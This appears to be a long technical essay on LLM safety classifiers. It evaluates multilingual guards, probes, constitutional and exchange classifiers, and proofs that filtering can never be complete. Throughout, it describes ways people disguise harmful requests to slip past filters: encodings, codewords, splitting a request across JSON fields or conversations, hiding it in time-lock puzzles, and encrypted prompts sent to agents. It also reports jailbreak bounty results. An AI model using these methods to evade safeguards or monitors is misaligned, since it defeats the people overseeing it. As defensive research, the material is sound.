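Software can first try simple repairs to malformed data, such as adding a missing bracket at the end. If they fail, a language model can attempt the rest. Song, Tang and colleagues (2025) used a model this way in *CallNavi, A Challenge and Empirical Study on LLM Function Calling and Routing* to fix invalid JSON before scoring it. For a safety check, the repaired record only has to keep the labels next to their values, even if it wouldn't work in a program. If the repair can't do that, the system can collect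 the quoted strings in order and classify them as one text.

The classifier can also truncate its input. The longest input in the CallNavi benchmark has 6,517 tokens, so a classifier limited to the first 2,048 would miss 69% of it. The system can split a long record into overlapping pieces, but this may separate a subject from its action again. Splitting the rebuilt list instead of the raw file, and repeating the full path beside every value, helps each piece make sense without the others.

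### JSON in ordinary software traffic

Long, nested records are normal in software. Song and colleagues' benchmark covers chatbots in ten areas, including banking and healthcare, and has 579 functions that a model can call. In the banking part, the model receives a JSON list of 91 functions and a short question such as "What is the balance for the account with ID 987654?" The hardest tasks need up to five calls, some of which depend on the results of earlier ones. A classifier that treated length or nesting as a sign of bad intent would block many of these requests. Because GPT-4o wrote the function descriptions, which people then checked, a tester also needs real records from the product's own traffic.

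False positives do more damage here than in a chat. A person who gets an unexpected refusal can rephrase the question, but a program that needs a JSON record may stop working. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, a service that handled ten million harmless records a day would also block 10,000 of them.

Much of this traffic is repetitive, so the extra checks require less computation. A bank's chatbot, for example, sends the same list of functions with every question, so the system can parse and check the list once, then rebuild only the parts that change. It should still classify the new values together with the descriptions of the functions they refer to, because an account number means little without them.

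Those descriptions rarely indicate how risky a function is. *Mind the GAP* (2026) notes that current tool formats have fields for a name, a description and parameters but none for safety information, and suggests adding a machine-readable one. A classifier could then apply a stricter threshold to a function that transfers money than to one that looks up train times. The main model would benefit only if its developers also trained it to use the new field.

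## Classifiers for many languages and encodings

Decoders, look-alike tables and summaries each undo one kind of disguise. A developer can cover many languages with a single check by translating every request into English, training a classifier on many languages, or reading the internal activity of the main model, which has to interpret the request anyway.

### Translating first

A developer can extend an English classifier to other languages by translating text into English first. Meta's *Translate, then Detect* (2025) tested this approach for detecting abusive online posts in 17 languages. The researchers translated the posts with four systems, scored the translations with English classifiers, and compared the results with those of classifiers that read the original text. They measured how often an abusive post scored higher than a harmless one.

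The best combination with translation outperformed the best classifier for the original text in 13 of 16 languages. This comparison favours translation, because the best combinations were picked after testing and more of them used translation. When the researchers used the same multilingual classifier on the original and translated text, translation still gave better results in 12 of the 16 languages. The classifiers that translation outperformed were trained on a different kind of text from the test posts, as is usual for languages with little labelled data. Compared with classifiers trained on the same kind of text as the posts, translation did better in only three of seven languages.

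Translation also helped more when the translator was better and when the language had more web text, which ranged from 280,000 documents in Amharic to over 600 million in Russian. It therefore helped least in the languages where developers most need it. And abusive posts are only a rough stand-in for harmful requests, which can be polite.

A language model used as a translator may refuse to translate, as Llama 3.1 8B sometimes did with abusive posts. If the system then scores the refusal message, it will find nothing wrong and let the original request through. Extra training on translation stopped the refusals but could make detection worse in low-resource languages. A simpler precaution is to send a request to a slower check whenever the translator refuses it.

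Translators can also make harmless text look harmful. The German wish "Hals- und Beinbruch!" means "Good luck!", but literally it is "Broken neck and leg!" Costa-jussà, Dale and colleagues (2023), in *Added Toxicity Mitigation at Inference Time for Multimodal and Massively Multilingual Translation*, call this added toxicity. Their filter removed 25% to 95% of it, depending on the material. Translators can make the opposite error and hide harm, for example by translating a local slang word for a drug literally. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) warns of both errors and adds that translation is especially likely to change the meaning of text in dialects and mixed languages.

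### PolyGuard and Qwen3Guard

A multilingual classifier avoids translating each request, but its developers usually use translation to make the training data. In *PolyGuard*, Kumar, Jain and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers for 17 languages on 1.91 million exchanges between people and chatbots. About 1.47 million were machine translations of an English safety dataset, and the rest were real conversations in many languages. Each translation kept the label of its English original.

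To check this, the researchers had three people rate each of 50 items per language. The majority verdict on a translation nearly always matched the verdict on its original (0.94 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The raters agreed much less with each other about what was harmful (0.46). Translation therefore seems to have preserved the labels fairly well, but many of the labels are open to dispute.

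Most comparisons of these classifiers use the F1 score, which combines precision, the share of blocked texts that are harmful, with recall, the share of harmful texts that the classifier blocks:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The 7-billion-parameter PolyGuard scored 87.1 out of 100 on its own test set, and Llama Guard 3 scored 68.0. But the test set was translated from the same English dataset as the training data. Versions of PolyGuard trained only on translations had an average F1 score of about 85 on this test, while those trained only on real conversations averaged about 65. On a separate collection of unsafe texts, the versions trained on real conversations did slightly better, catching 82.3% against 79.8%. Much of PolyGuard's lead on its own test therefore probably comes from the match between training and test data. Removing poor translations from the training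 data did not reliably help.

Mixing languages in a sentence reduced PolyGuard's score on one set of requests from 94.1 to 88.6. The score of MD-Judge, a classifier trained mainly on English, fell from 91.2 to 50.0.

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes classifiers with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters that support 119 languages and dialects. Of their 1.19 million training examples, 27% are in Chinese, 22% are in English, and only 5.6% are in languages outside the 13 most common. The developers translated examples into 15 additional languages. For most of the 119 supported languages, the classifiers must rely largely on what their base models learned about the language in pretraining.

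Qwen3Guard labels a text safe, controversial or unsafe. In strict mode the system blocks controversial texts, and in loose mode it allows them. The report compares F1 scores on RTP-LX, a collection of toxic prompts in many languages:

| Classifier | English | Chinese | Arabic | Indonesian | 30 other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 50.0 | 47.4 | 46.6 | 50.7 | 46.0 |
| WildGuard 7B | 93.9 | 80.6 | 17.3 | 41.5 | 37.5 |
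| PolyGuard 7B | 91.2 | 89.1 | 84.9 | 74.6 | 78.6 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict | 92.1 | 90.6 | 88.4 | 75.3 | 83.9 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, loose | 74.8 | 62.4 | 43.5 | 54.9 | 43.9 |

WildGuard shows the usual pattern of doing better in English than in other languages. Llama Guard 3 is equally weak in every language, probably because its policy permits much of what RTP-LX counts as toxic. Its even scores therefore don't show that it handles languages well. Indonesian is the fourth most common language in Qwen3Guard's training data, yet the model's strict score for Indonesian is the lowest in its row. PolyGuard, which had no Indonesian training data, does about as well in Indonesian, so that part of the test may be harder or labeled differently.

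The two Qwen3Guard rows come from the same model. Its score is lower in the 30 other languages than in English, by 8 points in strict mode and 31 in loose mode. It must therefore have labelled many harmful texts in those languages "controversial" instead of "unsafe". An operator who chose loose mode after testing in English would not notice this. But in a multilingual comparison in *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), the same model did better in loose mode, averaging 87.1 against 78.9 in strict mode, presumably because that test uses a different boundary between safe and unsafe.

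### OmniGuard: reading the main model's internal activity

In *OMNIGUARD*, Verma, Hines and colleagues (2025) detect harmful requests from the main model's internal representations. A multilingual model represents a sentence and its translation in similar ways in some of its layers, so a classifier trained on such a layer to recognise harm in some languages should also recognise it in others. The peer-reviewed version appeared in November 2025 as *MULTIGUARD*.

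The first step is to find the layer. For each sentence, the researchers average the layer's numbers over all tokens, which gives one list per sentence. They compare lists by their cosine, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction, and compute a universality score for the layer:

U-Score = average cosine between sentences and their own translations − average cosine between sentences and translations of other sentences

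Suppose "When does the library open?" has a cosine of 0.8 with its Zulu translation and 0.3 with unrelated Zulu sentences. If these figures are typical of the layer, its score is the difference, 0.5. A layer where both figures are 0.9 scores 0, because its representations of unrelated sentences are as similar as those of translations and so don't distinguish one meaning from another.

Verma and colleagues computed the score for Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, with 53 natural languages and 20 encodings, including Base64, hexadecimal, leetspeak and 14 Caesar shifts. For natural languages, the score peaked in layer 57 of 81. It was much lower for encodings, which suggests the model often failed to connect encoded text with its meaning.

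The second step is to train a small classifier on that layer. The researchers took 2,800 English examples, half of them harmful, and translated or encoded them. The training set covered 29 natural languages and 8 encodings, for a total of about 103,000 examples. PolyGuard used 18 times as many. The classifier is a neural network with two hidden layers of 512 and 256 units, and training it leaves Llama unchanged.

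The classifier's accuracy depended on which layer it used. Across four tests, it averaged 73.4% with layer 57, 68.3% with layer 75, 64.4% with layer 10 and 59.1% with the last layer. Only these four layers were tested, so a layer near 57 might do just as well.

### Checking OmniGuard's results

OmniGuard's accuracy looks strong in low-resource languages and far better than most on encodings. The last row shows what a classifier would score if it blocked every text:

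| Classifier | High-resource languages | Low-resource languages | Encodings |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 81.4% | 43.5% | 16.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 82.2% | 75.8% | 24.7% |
| PolyGuard | 94.5% | 79.2% | 21.3% |
| AegisGuard, defensive setting | 88.1% | 76.3% | 83.2% |
| OmniGuard | 88.3% | 85.6% | 73.1% |
| Blocking everything (calculated) | about 86% | about 86% | about 86% |

The percentages are averages over seven test sets. Five contain only harmful requests, and the other two are about half harmless. One classifier that flagged almost nothing scored about 0% on the five and 50% on the two. A classifier that blocked everything would score (5 × 100% + 2 × 50%) / 7 = 86%, more than any classifier scored on encodings. AegisGuard probably scored 83.2% by flagging nearly everything it couldn't read.

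OmniGuard's 73.1% on encodings is also weak evidence. A classifier that flagged 82% of all texts at random would get the same score: (5 × 82% + 2 × 50%) / 7 = 73%. OmniGuard may well do better than chance on some encodings, but we can't tell from this average. A version for images caught only 0.4% of harmful requests in pictures of Base64 text.

The two sets in which half the text is harmless give a fairer comparison, because a classifier gains nothing on them by blocking everything. Across all 73 languages and encodings, PolyGuard scored 78.3% and 76.5% on these sets, slightly more than OmniGuard's 76.7% and 75.1%. PolyGuard was also ahead in the languages and encodings that neither classifier had seen in training. When PolyGuard was retrained on the same 37 languages and encodings as OmniGuard, it averaged 75.1% on all seven sets, against OmniGuard's 81.9%, but it was still about a point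 ahead on each of the two half-harmless sets. OmniGuard's lead therefore comes from the other five sets, which contain no harmless text.

OmniGuard's accuracy of 76.7% on a test set that is half harmless means that its miss rate and false positive rate add up to about 47%. It would need a much stricter threshold for blocking to approach the 0.1% limit in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, and would then miss more harmful requests. Some of the "unseen" test languages are also closely related to languages in the training data. Croatian and Serbian are close to Bosnian, and Danish and Norwegian are close to Swedish.

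OmniGuard adapted quickly to requests spread over Python lists, stacks and strings. Its accuracy rose from about 50% to nearly 100% with fewer than five examples. But the harmful texts were requests and the harmless ones came from a collection of online comments, so the classifier may partly have learned to tell the two collections apart.

Despite these problems, a classifier inside the main model comes close by design to meeting a requirement that Wei and colleagues proposed, which is that a safety mechanism should understand as much as the model it protects. When Llama couldn't judge the mood of sentences in a language or encoding, OmniGuard was generally less accurate there too, but Llama is also less likely to give useful help with harmful requests in those cases.

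### Time and computation

Verma and colleagues timed the classifiers on AdvBench, which has 520 requests, using one graphics processor:

| Classifier | Total time | Time per request (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard | 409.9 s | 790 ms |
| Llama Guard 3 | 87.3 s | 170 ms |
| DuoGuard, a small multilingual classifier | 4.9 s | 9 ms |
| OmniGuard | 0.04 s | under 0.1 ms |

OmniGuard's time doesn't include running the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, which a service built on that model has to run anyway. A service built on another model would have to find a suitable layer and train a new network. A company that rents a model through a provider's interface can't see the model's internal activity, but the provider can build such a check itself, as Anthropic has done with its probe.

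PolyGuard would respond faster if it gave a single yes or no instead of writing out several verdicts and categories for each request. *Opir* (2026) describes small multilingual classifiers that produce a score without writing any text. They were trained on translations in 23 languages and built on base models that can respond in under 10 milliseconds.

### A worked choice

F1 scores are a poor guide to how a classifier will perform in a real service, because test sets contain a much larger share of harmful text than ordinary traffic does. *SingGuard* (2026) reports that Llama Guard 3 reached 95.7% precision, 58.1% recall and 80.8% accuracy on PolyGuard's test set. These figures imply that about 43% of the test set was harmful and that the classifier blocked about 2% of the harmless texts. If only 1% of a service's requests were harmful, the same classifier would block 58 harmful and about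 197 harmless requests in every 10,000, reducing its precision to 23%.

A developer should therefore compare miss rates and false positive rates. Suppose a service gets a million requests a day, of which 1% are harmful, and 5% of its traffic is in languages that its English classifier handles poorly. All the rates here are invented:

- The English classifier misses 10% of harmful requests in the languages it handles well and 45% in the weak ones. It blocks 0.5% of harmless requests in both.
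- A translator preserves the meaning of 85% of requests in the weak languages. The English classifier catches 90% of those and 30% of the garbled ones, so it catches 0.85 × 90% + 0.15 × 30% = 81%. False positives rise to 1%, and each translated request takes 300 milliseconds longer.
- A multilingual classifier misses 15% of harmful requests in the weak languages and blocks 0.8% of harmless ones. In the other languages it is slightly worse than the English classifier, with 12% missed and 0.6% blocked. It takes 100 milliseconds longer.

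| Per day | English classifier only | Translation for weak languages | Multilingual classifier for all | Multilingual classifier for weak languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed, weak languages (of 500) | 225 | 95 | 75 | 75 |
| Missed, other languages (of 9,500) | 950 | 950 | 1,140 | 950 |
| Harmless blocked, weak languages (of 49,500) | 248 | 495 | 396 | 396 |
| Harmless blocked, other languages (of 940,500) | 4,703 | 4,703 | 5,643 | 4,703 |
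| Average added delay per request | 0 | 15 ms | 100 ms | 5 ms |

Using the multilingual classifier for all traffic makes the service worse overall. It catches 150 more harmful requests in the weak languages but misses 190 more in the others, which make up 95% of traffic. Sending it only requests in the weak languages avoids those extra misses. Translation ranks second here. It would rank first if the translator preserved the meaning of 95% of requests, because the classifier would then catch 87% of the harmful ones, though translation would still block more harmless requests.

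The totals assume that harmful requests are spread evenly over all languages. People who want to disguise a request will choose a weak language, so the miss rates of 45%, 19% and 15% within the weak languages matter more than their 5% share suggests. A system that sends only some requests to the multilingual classifier also depends on its language detector, which could mistake "When does the umtapo wezincwadi open?" for English. It is safer to send every request to the multilingual classifier unless the detector is confident that the whole text is in a language the English classifier handles well.

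### Translated tests and local idiom

Most multilingual tests, like the training data, are translated from English, so a classifier can do well on them without knowing any slang, euphemism or insult that has no English original. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a classifier whose developers used PolyGuard's test set as an outside check. That test set and HaloGuard's own data come from different English sources, but both are translations. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* cites a test of hate speech in Southeast Asian languages in which classifiers had persistent trouble with implicit hate and were least accurate in Tagalog.

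*CultureGuard* (2025) describes an attempt to fix the training data by adapting English examples to each culture before translating them. To check the translations, the developers translated them back into English and compared the safety labels that an English classifier gave to the original and back-translated versions. This finds bad translations, but it may also reject the examples such a dataset needs most, those whose harm is clear only in the local language.

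*BabelSafe* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) avoids translation by extracting safety rules from official documents in 13 language settings and having language models write examples directly in each language. Some of the harmful requests resemble professional or bureaucratic enquiries. Native speakers agreed with 81.6% of the labels they checked. The benchmark includes Arabic and Turkish but no low-resource African language. Because each language has its own rules, a lower score in Turkish than in French doesn't prove that a classifier understands Turkish less well. After working with MultiJail, Zhang and colleagues concluded that no existing dataset is both natively written and comparable across languages.

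### Blocking people for their language

Many of these comparisons come from teams with their own classifier to promote. *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (2026) compares a broader set of 17 guards for AI agents, using the same requests in the original language and in translation. Of 77 combinations of guard and language, 39 showed a statistically significant change in missed harm or false positives, compared with the seven or eight or so expected by chance. The largest effect was in ShieldAgent, which changed 12.1% of its verdicts when the request was in Swahili, 10.5 percentage points more than in a placebo condition.

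In other languages, some guards blocked harmless steps that they had allowed in English, while others missed more harm. Every significant increase in misses was in a guard with fewer than 10 billion parameters. Nemotron Nano 9B caught 7.4 points less harm in Amharic and 4.5 points less in French, so the problem isn't limited to low-resource languages. These guards judged an agent's actions, as in the tests of data formats, so the results may not carry over to classifiers that judge the request itself.

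A classifier can learn to treat a language as a sign of harm, for instance if most of the Amharic examples in its training set are harmful. *HaloGuard 1.0* describes a shortcut in which non-Latin script alone raises the harm score, and its developers designed their multilingual data to remove it. Balancing the number of harmful and harmless texts in each script is an obvious remedy, but it doesn't protect dialects. If the harmless Arabic examples are all in the formal written language and the dialect examples come from abusive posts, a classifier can still learn to associate dialect with abuse.

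An average for the whole language would hide any difference in how the classifier treats dialect and the standard language. A tester can have speakers write the same harmless questions in both, then compare how many the classifier blocks. If it blocks more in dialect, the developer needs more harmless dialect examples. Translating English data is unlikely to supply them because translation software usually produces the standard language.

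## Checking answers as well as requests, and the limits of filtering

A useful answer to the question about the library will usually contain something like "The library opens at nine," however the user disguises the question. An output classifier can catch that sentence even if it couldn't have recognized the request, so a disguise that always gets past the input classifier may still fail.

This advantage disappears if the user also gets the model to disguise its answer:

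| Answer | What an output classifier needs to catch it |
|---|---|
| The library opens at nine. | ordinary English |
| VGhlIGxpYnJhcnkgb3BlbnMgYXQgbmluZS4= | the ability to read Base64, or a decoder |
| The bakery opens at nine. | the earlier message in which the user called the library "the bakery" |

A system can decode the Base64 answer just as it would decode a request. The sentence about the bakery is harder to catch because it looks ordinary, so a classifier has to read it together with the request.

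Checking answers also helps when a user has split a question across the fields of a JSON record. The model has to put the pieces together to answer, so an answer such as "The last train leaves York at 22:15" has the subject, action and place in one sentence.

### Written rules and synthetic examples

Anthropic's first system of this kind, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (January 2025), starts from written rules that the company calls a constitution. The rules define what is allowed as well as what is forbidden. Anthropic's announcement gives the example of allowing recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas.

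The developers turn the rules into training data in four steps:

1. A language model without safety training writes requests for every category in the rules, along with harmful and harmless answers.
2. Language models translate these texts, reword them and rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks. The meaning and the label stay the same.
3. Another model invents new attacks, and the developers add a large collection of ordinary harmless requests.
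4. The developers train an input classifier and an output classifier on the results.

The second step directly addresses mismatched generalisation. In Anthropic's tests, adding more kinds of rewriting generally made the classifiers more robust.

The input classifier also learns to block requests that set up a code for the answer, such as calling the library "the bakery". The output classifier scores the answer after every token, so the system can stop it partway through. In a test with about 10,000 jailbreak attempts, the system stopped 117 answers (1.17%) only after they had revealed something harmful.

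The output classifiers did better on disguises that the developers had kept out of the training data than on familiar ones. The researchers suggest that this is because an unfamiliar request can still produce a familiar kind of answer, and because the unfamiliar disguises tended to lower the quality of the answers, which may have made them look more suspicious.

### Results for the first system

Anthropic tested a prototype and a later, more practical version. It offered up to $15,000 to anyone who found a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly all the forbidden questions in a field, for the prototype. The test used ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Over two months, 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying, by Anthropic's estimate, and none succeeded. But the prototype also refused about 44% of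 ordinary Claude.ai traffic, so the result is weak evidence of how well a usable filter would work.

One participant seemed to have succeeded, but this was due to a fault in the surrounding software, which sent up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer. Testing should therefore cover the complete product as well as the classifier.

The later version used smaller classifiers and covered chemical weapons. The classifiers reduced the success rate of a large set of generated jailbreak prompts against Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 86% to 4.4%, so they stopped about 95% of the attempts that Claude's own training had not. The 95% figure is probably a little too high, because the researchers used the same prompts to choose the blocking thresholds. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points (about 19 conversations),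 an increase that was not statistically significant. They also required 23.7% more computation.

A public test in February 2025 was harder. According to Anthropic's announcement, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying to get answers to eight questions. Nobody succeeded in the first five days, but four people had by the end of the week, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Encodings were among the methods that worked against the output classifier. Blocking 95% of a fixed set of prompts evidently doesn't stop determined people who can adapt.

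### Reading the request and answer together

The successor, which *Constitutional Classifiers++* described in January 2026, replaces the separate classifiers with an exchange classifier. It first checks the request, then checks the answer in batches as the model writes it, each time together with the request. It can therefore connect "The bakery opens at nine" with the message that explained what "bakery" meant.

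The first exchange classifier cost 50% more to run than the old pair. To reduce the cost, the researchers put a cheaper check in front of it, which passes on only suspicious exchanges:

cost per exchange = cost of first check + share passed on × cost of second check

In the two-stage system, the first check used about a third as much compute as the second and passed on about 10% of exchanges. If the second check takes 1 unit of compute per exchange, the system averages 0.33 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43 units. The first check accounts for 77% of that, so reducing its compute saves the most.

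The final system uses a probe for the first check. The probe takes a weighted sum of numbers that the main model has already computed, so it adds almost no computation. It passes on about 5.5% of exchanges for further checking, which reduces the total computation to about 0.055, an eighth of the previous figure.

Training the probe was difficult because each label applied to a whole exchange, and many harmful exchanges begin harmlessly. The training procedure gives the most weight to the tokens that the probe scores as most likely to be harmful, so it doesn't push the probe to flag a harmless opening. The probe also averages its score over neighbouring tokens so that one odd word doesn't trigger a flag.

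For the exchanges it passes on, the system combines two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Combining the probe with the classifier works well because they tend to make different mistakes. Combining two separate classifiers helped less because their outputs agreed more often.

Here are the four designs, with the computing cost of the old pair set to 100. A serious vulnerability is an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of the eight test questions:

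| Design | Computing cost | Real traffic refused | Serious vulnerabilities | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 |
| Two-stage system | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 |
| Probe and classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 |

The clearest result is the fall in the extra computation required. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system adds roughly 1% to the computation used by Claude Opus 4.

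Refusals fell by about a third, from 0.073% to 0.05%, using the table's figure for the older design. Anthropic's summary reports an 87% drop because it starts from 0.38%, which comes from the small sample in the first paper. In the table, the final system refuses slightly more than the two designs immediately before it.

The security results are based on very few vulnerabilities. If the final system were no better than the old pair, there would still be about a 12% chance of testers finding at most one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts. The evidence for exchange classifiers is stronger when the three newer designs are combined. Testers found 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts on those designs, compared with 13 in 695,000 on the old pair. But the main model and the rewards for testers also changed between some of the tests.

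No tester found a universal jailbreak for the final system in about 1,700 hours. Experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system, but only with substantial effort and automated tools.

All these tests concerned weapons of mass destruction, and the paper gives no separate success rates for encodings, languages or data formats. A developer who wants to know how well such a system handles Zulu or nested JSON still has to test it on those inputs.

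### The argument from re-encoding

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) argues that a filter on answers can never be complete, because people can always express the same meaning in another code.

Suppose a filter must block "The library opens at nine" but allows "The bakery has fresh bread". Some code turns the first sentence into the second. If the user might know that code, the sentence about bread could be a coded message about the library, so a filter guaranteed to stop the message would have to block both sentences. The same reasoning applies to every other sentence, so the filter must block everything or allow everything.

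The proof assumes that the model can apply any encoding the user describes. Models in 2023 often made mistakes with this, but a model that can run programs comes closer to meeting the assumption. The proof also assumes that the filter has access only to the answer and has no information about which encodings the user knows.

That last assumption doesn't hold for an exchange classifier, because the model usually learns the code from the conversation, which the classifier can also read. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that their strict result doesn't apply to filters that cover both sides of the conversation, but they add that the user could describe the code as a computer program. Rice's theorem implies that no general method can tell what every possible program will do. Real computers have limited memory, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to them, but antivirus companies face much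 the same problem in practice.

Glukhov and colleagues also point out that a user can ask for harmless pieces in separate conversations and put them together afterwards. Even if a chatbot could answer only "yes" or "no", five questions would be enough to find out which of the day's 24 hours a library opens at. No filter that judges one conversation at a time can rule this out. But the user has to know which pieces to ask for and how they fit together, and for a complicated project that may be the hardest part.

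### The argument from computing power

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves a different kind of limit on filters that check requests. The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, a calculation that takes a set amount of time no matter how many computers work on it.

In a well-known puzzle, the solver squares a number repeatedly, each time keeping only the remainder after dividing by another number, n. Starting from 2 with n = 55, ten squarings give 16. The puzzle's maker knows that 55 is 5 × 11 and can use those factors to find a shortcut, because 2²⁴ leaves the same remainder. When n has hundreds of digits, nobody else can find its factors in a reasonable time, so everyone else has to do all the squarings.

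In the proof, the solution to the puzzle is the key to an encrypted request. The sender hides the puzzle and the encrypted request in the wording of an innocent message. For example, "When does the library open?" could stand for 0 and "What time does the library open?" for 1. A model with enough time can solve the puzzle, decrypt the request and follow it, but a filter with much less time can't distinguish the message from an ordinary one, however well it is trained.

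This result depends on several assumptions:

- Time-lock puzzles really have no shortcut for outsiders. Cryptographers believe this but haven't proved it.
- The filter is much faster than the model. This is realistic, since few companies would pay for a filter that costs as much to run as the model itself.
- Harmless messages vary enough to have room for hidden text.
- The filter can't see inside the model.
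- The model looks for such puzzles and obeys what it finds.

The last assumption is the least clearly true of today's chatbots. The theorem shows that such a model could exist, not that Claude or ChatGPT is one. Ball and colleagues concede that the model's behaviour may be contrived, but they argue that contrived weaknesses have become real ones before. In 2016, thieves took more than $60 million from an Ethereum smart contract, a program that handles digital money, by exploiting a flaw that had seemed only theoretical. This precedent is a reason to take the proof seriously, but it isn't evidence that anyone can do this to a current chatbot.

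The paper also includes a theorem about filtering answers, which holds even for filters with more computing power than the model. It assumes that neither the filter nor the model can directly check whether an answer is harmful, as with a business plan whose bad effects appear only later. The theorem is less relevant to plain instructions for something dangerous, which a good classifier can recognise.

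Both papers leave out checks that read the model's internal activity, such as Anthropic's probe or OmniGuard. If a model decodes a hidden request, traces of the decoded meaning may appear in that activity. The proofs don't rule out this defence, though nobody has shown that it always works.

### How much an incomplete filter helps

A filter can miss some attacks and still prevent a lot of harm, because the disguises that get through often make the model's answers worse. *Constitutional Classifiers++* measured this loss of quality, called the jailbreak tax, by applying two such disguises to GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Claude Opus 4 normally got 74.2% right, but its score fell to 49% with one disguise and 32.3% with the other. Guessing would give about 25%. Since the two disguises differed so much in their effect, someone may find another that lowers accuracy much less.

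Small losses add up when a project has many steps. *Constitutional Classifiers* illustrates this with a simple model in which every step has to succeed. A user completes a step 95% of the time with a full answer and 50% of the time with a half-detailed one. The best tester of the prototype got full answers to six of the ten questions, so the researchers assume a 60% chance of a full answer and a 40% chance of a half-detailed one:

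chance per step = 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.50 = 0.77

| Steps | Success without classifiers | Success with classifiers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 77% | 1.2 times |
| 10 | 60% | 7% | 8 times |
| 50 | 8% | 0.0002% | about 36,000 times |

The paper gives the reduction for 50 steps as five orders of magnitude, somewhat more than its assumptions imply. The exact figure hardly matters, because real people can notice a mistake and ask again, and because the 60% comes from the prototype that refused 44% of ordinary traffic. The general point is sound for long technical projects, but it provides little reassurance about harms that take a single step, such as writing one fraudulent email.

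Filters also slow attackers down. If a disguise takes an expert 30 hours to find, many people won't be able to use it, at least until someone publishes it.

### Checking text again after decoding

An AI agent can decode text long after the input classifier has checked it. In August 2026, SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* reported that an AI system had decrypted instructions that its safety checks had received only in encrypted form. A similar method had worked against Google's Gemini, but according to Punto Informatico's *Grok svela dati personali con la generazione dei riassunti*, Google has since strengthened its protections and Gemini can resist the method.

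The lesson for defenders is to check text again wherever the system decodes it. In an agent, that means checking:

- the user's request;
- every web page, email or file before the model acts on it;
- the result of every tool, especially one that decodes, decrypts, unpacks or translates;
- every action before the agent carries it out, especially one that sends data elsewhere;
- the final answer.

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise a library's web page, and the page contains a Base64 string. The system first checks the string in its encoded form. If the agent then runs a decoder and gets "The library opens at nine", the system should classify that sentence before the model continues. The model may also decode the string in its own reasoning, which leaves no tool result to check, so the system has to monitor the reasoning or the model's internal activity.

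Repeated checks add false positives, as scoring every Caesar shift does. With a false positive rate of 0.05% per check, 20 checks could wrongly stop up to 1% of harmless tasks. Following a first check that uses little compute with a better one reduces this problem. The agent can also pause and ask the user instead of abandoning the task.

A system can limit the damage even when every check fails. Glukhov and colleagues recommend access controls, a method from computer security that gives each person or program only the permissions it needs. For example, an agent that has just read an unknown web page could need the user's approval before sending private data. This protection doesn't depend on understanding the page, so it still works when the page contains instructions in a code that no classifier can read.

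### Account monitoring and rapid retraining

Someone looking for a disguise that works usually fails many times first. If the classifiers stop 95% of attempts, a user sets them off 19 times, on average, for each success. In its announcement, Anthropic suggests monitoring traffic for users who repeatedly set off the classifiers and investigating them more closely. Monitoring can also connect harmless-looking pieces of a request that a user has split across several conversations.

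Innocent users will set off the classifiers too. At a false positive rate of 0.05%, a user who sends 1,000 harmless requests a month gets a false alarm about every two months. The chance of five or more in one month would be about 1 in 6,000 if the errors were independent, but it is higher for some users because their errors are related. A chemistry teacher asks about chemistry every day, and a classifier that misreads one Zulu message will probably misread others. A human reviewer should therefore read the flagged conversations before the company suspends an account.

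People can get around monitoring by opening several accounts, and it is no help with open models that people run on their own computers.

When reviewers find a new disguise, the developers can retrain the classifiers quickly because most of the training data is synthetic. They can rewrite harmful and harmless examples in the new form and add them to the training set. *Constitutional Classifiers* warns that low-quality attack examples can make a classifier worse, so the developers should first confirm that the rewritten requests still work on an unprotected model. They also need to repeat the older tests, since a classifier may improve overall but get worse at catching a disguise it used to catch.
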